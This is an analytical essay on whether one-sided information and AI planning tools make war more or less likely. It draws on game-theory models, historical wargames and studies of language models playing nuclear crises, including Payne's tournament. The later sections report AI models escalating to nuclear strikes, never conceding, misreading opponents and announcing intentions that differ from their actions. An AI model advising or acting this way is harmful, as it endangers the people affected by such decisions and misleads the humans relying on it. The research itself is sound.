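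Even a flawed tool can reduce the overall risk of war. Suppose it places one rival in five one cost band too high whenever there is a higher band. War then follows in 15% of crises instead of 37.5%, but the tool causes half of these wars, because they are with rivals that would have accepted a demand of 0.65. Knowing the error rate would not lead the equipped side to prevent them. When the tool reports a cost between 0.2 and 0.3, demanding 0.7 instead of 0.6 gains 0.1 four times out of five and loses 0.2 the fifth time, so the equipped side would still demand 0.7.

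The result depends on who makes the demand. The rival only has to compare accepting the demand with fighting, so a tool that revealed the equipped side's costs would not change its answer. War is therefore as likely when both sides have a tool as when only the demanding side has one, and as likely when neither has one as when only the rival does. The imbalance itself adds nothing to the likelihood of war, by the sum used earlier to compare the four cases. In real negotiations both sides usually make demands, and the result would be less clear-cut.

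### Accurate news that raises the risk

Even accurate information can make war more likely. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) studies a similar game in which the demanding side does not know its chance of winning. That side receives either good or bad news, and good news is more likely when its true chance of winning is higher. The news might come from a skirmish, espionage, wargames or training exercises.

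Suppose that the demanding side's chance of victory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. Without news, the demanding side asks for 0.9 of the prize and the chance of war is 80%. After bad news it asks for only 0.7, but the chance of war rises to 84%, because the rival is probably stronger than the demanding side had thought and the demand doesn't fall enough to make up for it. Fey shows that bad news has this effect whenever the two sides' combined costs are below a quarter of the prize.

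Good news lowers the risk to about 67% in the same example. Since both kinds of news are equally likely beforehand, the average risk is just under 76%, so the signal still lowers the risk overall. But a government that runs a single simulation and gets a discouraging result may be closer to war than if it had never run it. More signals reduce this problem only slowly. With five signals and combined costs below about 0.12, there is at least a one in six chance that the signals together raise the risk above its original level. For any costs of war, the risk approaches zero only as the number of signals grows without limit.

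### Satellites and intelligence reports

Reconnaissance satellites are a useful historical parallel, because for decades some states had them and most did not. Early and Gartzke (2021) examined in *Spying from Space* whether these satellites discourage conflict. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say they compared data on which countries had such satellites with data on militarised disputes between 1950 and 2010. They conclude that satellites appear to have contributed to peace by making surprise attacks, and therefore successful invasions, harder.

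If satellites make war less likely, they do so through a different mechanism from better bargaining, because they can show tanks near a border but not how much a government would suffer to keep a province. Their effect is hard to isolate because the first states with satellites were also great powers with nuclear weapons.

Evidence about a single government is closer to the case where only one side has the tool. The dissertation *A Spy in the Fold* analysed the text of the US President's Daily Brief from 1961 to 1973 and linked high-grade intelligence to a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of a crisis. This supports the argument that better information on one side makes war less likely, though good intelligence may be easier to collect on countries that are not close to a crisis.

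Lindsey (2016) argued in another dissertation that under broad conditions states often fail to gather information about their opponents or to disclose it about themselves, so the ability to collect information does not break the link between uncertainty and war. Fearon noted that leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight during a crisis, but he knew of no clear instance in which they took a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that they themselves were less likely to win. If that pattern holds, a decision-support tool would matter most for judging a rival's willingness to fight, which is what sensors measure worst.

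Uncertainty is also a poor predictor of any particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of this theory, holds that the theory's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining one war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the bargaining example, a demand of 0.65 likewise leads to war with one rival and peace with another, and the rivals differ only in a cost that the demanding side cannot see.

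### Knowing one's own stakes

The equipped side might learn what winning would be worth to it, rather than learning about its rival or the balance of strength as in the earlier cases. Sorokin and Winter (2026) analysed this kind of knowledge in a game of endurance in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*.

In their game, a confrontation escalates until one party concedes or a disaster, such as a wider war, occurs. Each party chooses how far to go before conceding, without knowing at what level disaster will come. If one concedes in time, it receives a payoff of 1 and the other receives 1 plus its own benefit from prevailing. If disaster comes first, both receive nothing. Each party has a private estimate of its own benefit, and the two benefits are unrelated. "Peace" means that one party concedes before disaster occurs.

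In the first case, neither party knows more than the average benefit, μ. A party that holds out a moment longer risks its safe payoff of 1 for the chance of gaining μ. The expected loss and gain are equal if the opponent is 1/μ times as likely to concede at that moment as disaster is to strike. Since either party may concede, a concession is 2/μ times as likely as disaster, so the probability of peace is 2/(2 + μ).

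If the benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, then μ = 5 and the probability of peace is 2/7, or 0.286. If both parties learn their own benefits exactly, it rises to 0.533. A narrower range leaves less to learn, so the gain is smaller. The probability rises from 0.667 to 0.792 for benefits between 0 and 2, and from 0.800 to 0.873 for benefits between 0 and 1.

With better information, the parties differ more in how long they hold out. A government that learns the disputed strait is worth little to it concedes early, while one that learns it is worth a great deal holds out longer. The confrontation ends as soon as one party concedes, so the party with the lower estimate determines how long it lasts. On average, each party still plans to run the same amount of risk before conceding. More accurate information spreads out both parties' estimates around an unchanged average, and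 Sorokin and Winter prove that peace becomes more likely whenever this happens. Both parties' expected payoffs also rise.

The condition that the average stays the same is important because both parties hold out longer if the benefits themselves grow. In one of the paper's examples, the average benefit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the probability of peace falls from 0.873 to 0.805, and both parties end up worse off. A planning tool that led its owners to value victory more highly would tend to make peace less likely, even if they regarded it simply as better information.

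The theorems are about a government learning its own benefit, not its enemy's. The two benefits are unrelated, so a government that learns its own neither learns nor reveals anything about its opponent's. The theorems also don't cover facts that matter to both sides, such as how much oil a disputed field contains. Public descriptions of Maven are about finding and striking an enemy's forces. The theorems would apply to a tool that Washington used to learn what an open Strait of Hormuz is worth to the United States after subtracting the costs of keeping it open.

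### Why more dangerous steps need not mean less peace

In the same model, the probability that disaster has already struck depends on how far the confrontation has gone. Sorokin and Winter call this relation the "escalation technology". Changing it alone does not change the probability of peace.

Suppose disaster is equally likely at every step, and something doubles that risk. Each party then plans to concede after half as many steps, so it runs the same total risk as before. This adjustment exactly offsets the change in risk for any escalation technology that meets the model's conditions, and Barry Nalebuff found a similar result in 1986. So one cannot presume that hotlines, buffer zones and better early warning make peace more likely merely by making each step safer. They may still help in other ways, such as by limiting the damage if disaster occurs.

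The probability of peace in this model also would not fall if AI tools made every step of a crisis more dangerous. But the model assumes that both sides know the escalation technology. When only one side has a new tool, the other may not realise that the steps have become more dangerous. It would then hold out too long, and the model's result would no longer follow.

### When only one party learns more

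Most of these results compare two equally ignorant parties with two equally informed ones, but a one-sided tool improves only one party's knowledge. Sorokin and Winter find that if the parties start out equal, a sufficiently small improvement on one side still makes peace more likely, by half as much as the same improvement on both sides. For example, if a slight improvement for both would add two percentage points to the probability of peace, the same improvement for one would add about one point. The imbalance itself therefore adds no danger when the changes are small.

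This argument cannot be repeated to justify a large advantage, because the parties are no longer equal after the first improvement. From an unequal start, the effect can reverse. Suppose both benefits lie between 0 and 1, and one party knows its own benefit exactly while the other knows little more than the average. The probability of peace is about 0.99999. If the less informed party also becomes fully informed, the probability drops to 0.873. At some points between these extremes, even a tiny improvement in the less informed party's knowledge makes peace less likely.

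Peace is nearly certain in the very unequal arrangement because the ignorant party concedes almost at once to most opponents, so the confrontation has little time to become dangerous. If both parties knew only the average, the probability of peace would be 0.8. The very unequal arrangement is the most peaceful of the three.

The unequal result should not reassure anyone who plans to rely on a large information advantage. The game can have several equilibria, and the result depends on selecting one by assuming that each party has a tiny chance of being a fanatic who never concedes. RAND's historical cases also suggest that weaker opponents seldom give way so readily.

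Nobody yet knows whether, when two sides start with equally good information, a large improvement on one side could make peace less likely than it was at the start. Sorokin and Winter searched numerically for such a case and found none, but they have not proved that none exists. They make no claim about which side ends up better off. In their model, both sides learn everything before the confrontation begins, whereas a real headquarters might rerun its simulations every few hours. A government that expects a better estimate tomorrow has a reason to wait, and the model does not include that choice.

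### When self-knowledge causes war

In a different game, learning about one's own strength can cause the problem that information was supposed to solve. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) also models a single demand that a rival must accept or refuse. The rival does not know its own strength at first, but it can spend resources to learn it in secret, for example through a military exercise or a weapons test. The side making the demand cannot see whether the rival has done this.

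The earlier bargaining example can be adapted to this game. If the rival knows only that its cost of war is somewhere between 0 and 0.4, it expects a cost of 0.2, so it accepts a demand of 0.70 and there is no war. If the rival learns its exact cost, the demanding side faces the original problem again, because the rival now has information that the demanding side lacks. The demanding side then demands 0.65, and war follows 37.5% of the time.

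As such knowledge becomes more costly, the chance of war can rise before it drops to zero. With these numbers, the rival always learns its strength if doing so costs less than about 0.028 of the prize, and never does if it costs more than 0.05. Between those values it learns only some of the time, and the demanding side has to guess. As the cost approaches 0.05, the rival learns less often, but the demand rises from 0.65 towards 0.70. The higher demand has the larger effect, so the chance of war climbs towards 40%, then drops to zero once the cost passes 0.05. Gibilisco and colleagues find more generally that the risk of war peaks when learning is moderately costly.

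Secret learning can also prevent a war. When uncertainty is large compared with the losses from fighting, the side making demands may ask for so much that an uninformed rival would refuse, but the rival may accept if it has secretly learned that it is weaker than it thought.

The two models give different results mainly because they describe different kinds of crisis. In the endurance game, either side can end the confrontation at any time, so it helps if one of them learns that it has little to gain. In the bargaining game, one side issues a demand without knowing what the other has learned about itself. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914 resembles the bargaining game, while the long stand-off over the Strait of Hormuz looks more like the endurance game.

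## What older wargames show about simulating an opponent

In the bargaining examples, the equipped side needed only one number about its rival, the rival's cost of war. A real planning staff has to estimate such numbers, and the rival's likely moves, by imagining how another government would act. Officers did this by hand in wargames for more than a century before software could help them, and in a few cases historians can compare the opponent they imagined with the one they met. None of these older games involved AI, and most were less one-sided than they look, so applying them to a one-sided AI tool is an inference.

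### What an opponent model has to contain

A model of an opponent has to include the opponent's aims. In the example of the strait, a fleet that has come to seize an island will react to escorts differently from one that has come to impress voters at home. Aims also determine how much punishment a government will accept. Starting in 1962, American officials played a series of wargames about Vietnam called SIGMA. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that in the first game, the team playing the communist side said its objective was "to win even though it might take years", while the American team seemed to want only to avoid losing.

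The model must also include the opponent's beliefs, even the false ones. The neighbour's admiral will respond to what he thinks the escorts are for, even if headquarters intended something else. A well-informed staff finds this hard to simulate because it has to set aside what it knows. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012), German wargame directors between the world wars dealt with this by giving each commander only the information he would have had in a real battle.

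Decision speed matters because a government that needs two days to issue an order cannot respond to a twelve-hour move before it is over. A simulation that has it respond immediately will understate what a fast attacker could gain. A headquarters that expects a reply within the hour may also mistake a slow government's silence for defiance.

Domestic limits on a government are the easiest part of a simulation for a military staff to leave out. A parliament, a rival ministry or the fear of a coup can stop a government from fighting, or from backing down. A simulation can also leave out politics altogether, as German wargames did before the First World War. From 1897 the chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, rehearsed an invasion of France through Belgium in games that routinely ended with the French army surrounded. Vego writes that none of these games considered the political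 and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country, though some sources hold that Schlieffen saw the consequences and misjudged Britain's attitude. In 1914 the march through Belgium brought Britain into the war.

### Why opponent models fail

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an opponent sees and weighs things as one's own side does. It is tempting because every staff knows its own government best. Software doesn't remove the problem. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told SIGNAL Media that replicating an adversary is a "much harder question" for language models than replicating his own side's players, which is already hard.

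Simulating an opponent is difficult partly because there is little data on how it behaves in a crisis. A navy can watch a neighbour's fleet exercise a hundred times and never see how it acts in one. If a government has faced three crises and backed down in all of them, the 95% confidence interval for how often it backs down still extends as low as 29%. More text about the country does not increase the number of crises observed. The German directors even warned against replaying historical battles, because the psychology and personalities of the people involved would differ from the first move onward.

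An opponent may also change its behaviour because it suspects that someone is modelling it. For example, an attacker might have a choice of a northern or a southern road, and win if the defender's best troops are on the other one. Without a forecast, the attacker puts its chance of winning at 50%, and it doesn't attack because it requires a chance above 60%. Then an analyst notices that the defender sent its best troops north in nine exercises out of ten. An attack in the south now looks 90% likely to succeed, so the attacker goes to war. But a defender with a comparable tool could spot the same pattern in its own exercises and break it by choosing a road for its best troops at random. The attacker's chance would then fall back to 50%, and studying old exercises further would not raise it.

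In this example, war occurs only when the attacker alone has the forecast. By the sum used earlier to compare the four cases, the imbalance itself adds 50 percentage points of risk, whereas it added none in the bargaining game. The results differ because the forecast here helps its owner win a war, while in the bargaining game it helped its owner find a demand the rival would accept.

### The German games before the attack on France

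On 27 September 1939, with Poland almost beaten, Hitler told his commanders that he wanted to attack France as soon as possible. The army's experts thought this hopeless. Ulrich Liss, head of the intelligence branch for western armies, and his superior pointed to strong Belgian fortifications and to sixty French and British divisions on the Belgian border. The operations chief, Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, saw no prospect of success before 1942. The historian Ernest May describes these meetings in the opening chapter of *Strange Victory*, which is excerpted on the book's Barnes & Noble page.

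Between Christmas and New Year, the same two men took part in a game that supported the opposite conclusion. Stülpnagel directed it, and Liss commanded the enemy side with instructions to decide as an enemy commander would. The game used the actual German plans and the latest intelligence. According to Vego, it showed the "compelling effectiveness" of a thrust through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg. In May's account, Liss played a French command that was slow to recognise and respond to the main attack.

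The forecast was correct. In May 1940 the French sent their best divisions into Belgium and kept no strategic reserve for the Ardennes front. Their commander, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio link to his officers there. The high command didn't understand what was happening until it was too late, according to a review of May's book in The New York Review of Books.

Liss had avoided mirror-imaging by not giving his French generals the freedom to improvise that German generals had. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the same work credits his success to the years he had spent mastering French and British doctrinal publications. He had good data on how those armies meant to fight, which this game required, but a game about whether France would make peace after losing Paris would have required different information.

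One success is limited evidence for a method, especially if luck contributed a great deal to the German victory, as May thinks it did. The New York Review's critic doubts that France came so close to winning and blames deeper weaknesses, such as poor generals and an inefficient chain of command. On that view, Liss's success looks less like luck, because he had identified faults that would have shown up in most versions of the battle.

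Hitler had demanded an attack three months before the game, and France and Germany were already at war, though their front was quiet, so the game did not cause the attack. It did provide a better way to carry out a deliberate escalation and gave sceptical generals reasons to believe in the plan. In the earlier formula for crisis stability, this raised the expected value of striking first. If the Germans had attacked through central Belgium in the autumn, as Hitler originally wanted, they would have met the best Allied troops where those troops expected to fight. Simulating the opponent accurately helped to prevent a military failure, but that is different from preventing a war.

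France had also simulated a German attack. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was to command the French Second Army in wartime, held exercises which indicated that the Ardennes could not be defended. His estimate of how long a German breakthrough would take was wrong by only three hours. Colleagues accused him of pessimism. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a study of Allied planning, argues that Gamelin and his staff set up their forces to fail before the offensive began. France therefore had a good forecast, but its commanders did not act on it. If they had, the German game's assumptions about the French would have been out of date.

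Germany changed its invasion plan after its opponents learned of it. In January 1940 the Belgians obtained information about the plan by chance, and Gamelin took it as confirmation that the main attack would come through Belgium. The Germans knew about the leak. They shifted the main attack to the Ardennes and sent weaker troops into central Belgium as a decoy. The December game had already explored the Ardennes route, so the leak probably strengthened an existing idea. Even so, Gamelin's information was genuine, and it became worthless partly because the Germans knew he had it.

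The same staff later concluded from planning games in late 1940 that German forces would be insufficient to invade the Soviet Union unless they broke Soviet resistance before reaching a line running roughly from Lake Peipus through Minsk to Kiev. Germany invaded the following June.

### The Japanese games before Midway

In the Japanese navy's wargames before the attack on Midway in June 1942, the officer playing the American commander did what Admiral Chester Nimitz later did, with results remarkably close to those of the real battle. According to *H-006-1* (Cox, 2017), an overview by the director of the US Navy's history office, the umpire ruled these actions "impossible" and restored the Japanese losses. In the real battle, American carriers waited in ambush north-east of Midway, and Japan lost four carriers and more than 3,000 sailors.

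An umpire can have a good reason to refloat a sunken ship, because the other players may still need to rehearse a landing. The greater mistake is to leave the plan unchanged after the sinking. Japan's operations order stated that "the enemy lacks the will to fight", and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto believed that he would have to lure demoralised Americans into battle. He therefore dispersed his fleet to hide its size, and his battleships followed several hundred miles behind the carriers, too far away to help them. Yamamoto had a flattering opponent model, in which the enemy behaved as the plan required. This differed from mirror-imaging because he credited the Americans with less fighting spirit than his own men had.

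Software can produce the same overconfidence if someone removes the runs that look absurd. In the example of the strait, escorts scored 2 and patrol aircraft scored 3. If the staff discard every run that ends in an exchange of fire because they think the neighbour would never dare, the averages rise to 7.4 for escorts and 4.0 for patrol aircraft, and escorts, the more dangerous plan, now rank first.

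At Midway the Americans had the information advantage. Their codebreakers had identified the Japanese force's target and its approximate size and date of attack. Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, had spent years in Japan learning the language. He combined the intercepts with his understanding of how Japanese officers thought to predict the bearing, distance and time at which the Americans would first detect the carriers. Nimitz later said the estimate was "five degrees, five miles, and five minutes off", though Cox puts the error slightly higher.

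Japan's formal simulation of Midway modeled the opponent poorly, while one American officer understood well how Japan would act. Without American intelligence, Yamamoto's overconfidence might not have led to defeat. The two countries had also been at war for six months, so the case shows how a staff comes to trust a bad plan but offers little evidence about how a crisis becomes a war.

### The SIGMA games and the bombing of North Vietnam

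The SIGMA games came before a major escalation, which makes them more relevant to crises. They combined military moves with politics, economics and diplomacy, and each took almost 1,000 hours to design and run. In April 1964, three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies played one over four days. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists the game's adjudication as free, meaning umpires relied on judgement rather than fixed rules.

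Late that summer, General Earle Wheeler, one of the most senior American officers, led the team that played North Vietnam in another Pentagon game. When the American team bombed the North, Wheeler's team did not give in and sent more troops into the South. According to Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever. In the actual war, the United States began sustained bombing of the North a few months later.

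The case for bombing rested on a model of the opponent in which Hanoi would surrender to save its factories. Wheeler's team rejected that assumption. General Curtis LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were among the critics who thought the games biased or useless, and one complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that they stressed human emotions over rational calculations of damage. In effect, he wanted the games to simulate a North Vietnam that calculated its losses as the Pentagon did.

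The bombing's failure is not enough reason to dismiss LeMay's side of the argument. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Bombing as Policy Tool Vietnam* sets out a rival explanation for the failure, that limits on targets and a gradual increase in the bombing gave North Vietnam time to adapt. The games were right about the campaign the United States fought, but they are weaker evidence about the much heavier one some air commanders wanted.

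Accounts differ on whether the games' warning reached President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the study that included the late-summer game, believed that the president had probably read the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the findings went beyond McNamara. The findings certainly reached other senior officials. In 1964, Undersecretary of State George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective. Ford's *The US Decision To Go Big*, a history on the CIA's website, says policymakers ignored game results that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing.

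Robert Johnson gave a more sympathetic reason. Policymakers felt they had no alternative, because a negotiated settlement would probably have led to an early communist takeover, and his own committee could not suggest a strategy that would prevent one. A ranked list of options could make such a warning even easier to miss, because a commander who looks only at the order will not notice if every plan is bad.

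SIGMA is the closest of the three historical cases to a simulation that only one side had. It still fails the strict test of one-sided adoption, because American policy would probably have been much the same without the games. There is no obvious reason why matching games in Hanoi would have changed that.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested whether a language model could take the role that Liss and Wheeler had played. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The humans had thirty minutes each turn to agree by majority on an alliance response. If they failed, NATO as a whole did nothing, though individual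 countries could still act.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an opponent model whose prompt gave different weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. The model also had to apply a penalty for escalation, calculated by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability. The weights could shift slightly during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite decisions.

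The model plausibly applied pressure short of war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back. Several of the model's moves seemed realistic to them and to the four Russia specialists who reviewed the game.

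The specialists who reviewed the simulation mainly complained that the simulated Russia was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, sent a personal message between leaders or reacted out of proportion. It raised the pressure in measured steps, sometimes apparently regardless of what NATO did, whereas the specialists expected swings between restraint and sudden, drastic action. Corruption, supply problems and false reports from subordinates also never interfered with its orders.

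Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which described Russia as a set of institutions and said almost nothing about how its leader takes risks. The escalation penalty also rewarded caution, and it counted domestic instability only as a cost of escalating. The specialists said avoiding humiliation often matters more to Moscow than material costs and benefits. To represent a ruler who thinks backing down will endanger him at home, the penalty would need to count domestic instability as a cost of backing down. Language models' tendency to produce reasoned, consensus-style text may have added to the effect.

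The model also made simpler errors. It cited a 1974 maritime safety convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" that the convention does not provide for, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A newer model might avoid these mistakes, but the designers would still have to supply the leadership profile they left out. It is also unclear whether each turn gave a government about five hours or a day to respond, which would affect how it behaves as an opponent. According to Wolfe's main text, the five turns covered about 24 hours in total, but according to an appendix, each turn covered about 24 hours.

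ChatGPT played the adversary and advised nobody, and the attachés' side had no such tool, so the game did not test one-sided decision support. It was played only once, with no comparison to a human team in the Russian role, so the only evidence is expert opinion on whether the behaviour looked right. The game still suggests what could happen if a headquarters put a similar model in its planning software. A simulated opponent that never overreacts makes bold plans, such as sending escorts through the strait, look safer than they are.

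## Whether language models give escalatory advice

Specialists who reviewed the Svalbard game thought its simulated Russia was too calm. In another wargame, a language model chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. A planning tool built on a language model would have the model's tendencies. If only one side had such a tool, any tendency to escalate would enter only that side's plans, and the opponent would have to respond to it.

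Most of the evidence comes from games in which language models made the decisions for every side and no human officer could reject a plan. Any conclusion about models advising humans on only one side is therefore an inference.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days in a world of eight fictional nations, all played by the same language model. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models from 2023, ten times each, in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored de-escalation at −2 points, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28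 and a nuclear strike at 60.

Every model escalated at first, even in the neutral situation, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. GPT-3.5 had the largest rise in the neutral situation, from an average score of 10.15 to 26.02. The paper reports this as a 256% increase, but the correct figure is 156%.

In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 in the neutral situation, nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of actions, but with eight nations acting every day for two weeks, that averaged 1.2 strikes per run. The share was much higher for GPT-4-Base, at about 7%. That model had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) concludes that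 such training is important.

Rivera's study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played advisers to the US president in 48 teams. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing, and each simulated such a team's discussion and decisions 80 times.

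The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did (16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o). On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting. Individual actions on the second move showed no clear pattern. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive on the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. These results don't support the stronger claim, sometimes made in later accounts, that the models were simply more aggressive than people.

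Some of the smaller findings are more worrying for anyone who wants advice from such a model. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order of importance. The models also made more aggressive choices when they had to simulate a discussion instead of stating the team's decision directly. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. A planning tool with this last fault would simulate an admiral in the same way whatever headquarters had learned about his character.

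### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

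On every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither could see what the other was choosing that turn. The list of 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only verbal descriptions. For example, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000.

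The player who took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally ending up one to three steps higher than the player intended, and only that player would know it was a mistake.

The table shows how often each model reached certain levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

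| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice through accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Payne calls the results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a blog post about the study.

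### The 95% figure

The paper reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, a figure commentators often repeat. It also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In both cases, 95% means 20 of 21 games. The only game in which neither side crossed the tactical threshold was GPT-5.2 against itself.

"Tactical use" is also a loose label, because it covers every action numbered 450 or more, including two threats against cities (850 and 950) that involve no explosion. Claude once described such a threat as a way to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which no strike followed, states used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.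 The number of deliberate strikes could be lower still, because an accident could turn a threat into a strike and 86% of the games had at least one accident.

The length of the games inflates the figure too. Six of the 30 options were at 450 or above, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them on a fifth of its turns, and would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of doing so at least once in ten turns. A high rate per game is therefore weak evidence that the models were inclined to use nuclear weapons.

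The models' failure to make any concessions is better evidence of a lean toward escalation. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and a random player would choose one about 27% of the time. The models made roughly 650 choices and never picked any of the eight. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. In a real crisis that would be a considerable de-escalation, so the models could reduce the violence. Payne suggests that training might make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treated every concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules also discouraged concessions, because the player who took the milder action usually lost territory.

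### Deadlines and mistaken forecasts

GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak was 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, midway between the two threats against cities, and it won six of eight games.

The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the leaders learned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that hesitation would mean annihilation. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Whatever the cause, a buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended crises would have thought it cautious.

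Its opponents made a similar mistake. In a stand-off due to end on turn 12, Claude had almost won by turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking", and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluff and, just before the nuclear strikes, predicted an all-out conventional attack.

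On average, Claude's forecasts differed from the opponent's actual move by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a scale that reaches 1,000. The scale is uneven, with everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war falling between 3 and 100, so an error of 85 points can be the difference between sanctions and a general mobilisation. Depending on the model, 6% to 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

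A planning tool with the same tendency would be dangerous even if it never recommended an attack. Suppose the neighbour in the strait has held its fire in several earlier encounters, and the tool treats this as a sign of weakness. It might then estimate the chance of the neighbour firing on escorts at 1% instead of 5%. In the earlier example, that difference was enough to move escorts to the top of the commander's list.

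### When one player is more aggressive than the other

Language models played both sides in Payne's tournament, but the models differed enough for a rough comparison. In one scenario, allies were watching to see whether each leader would stand firm. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. GPT-5.2 never went above a nuclear demonstration in this scenario, so Claude did most of the escalating. A game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities.

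One aggressive player was therefore enough to turn the crisis nuclear, and a second escalated it further. The added risk seems to come more from each aggressive player than from the imbalance itself. But each pairing played only one game, and a person with Claude as an adviser might not have followed its advice to escalate.

### Games in which models held back

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation in their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players set their own aims and could make any move. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

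In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, and the article does not name the models. So few peaceful runs cannot rule out frequent nuclear use, and League and Dawson say that their runs cannot establish the cause. Still, the results differ enough from Payne's to cast doubt on the idea that language models escalate in any crisis.

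In an earlier game at George Mason University, an AI was more cautious than people. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, which the university's National Security Institute ran in December 2023, before its Svalbard game. People played a committee of senior American officials in one version, and GPT-4 simulated the same committee in the other. In both versions, a US destroyer was disabled in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were preventing other ships from helping it. A human team played China against each committee separately.

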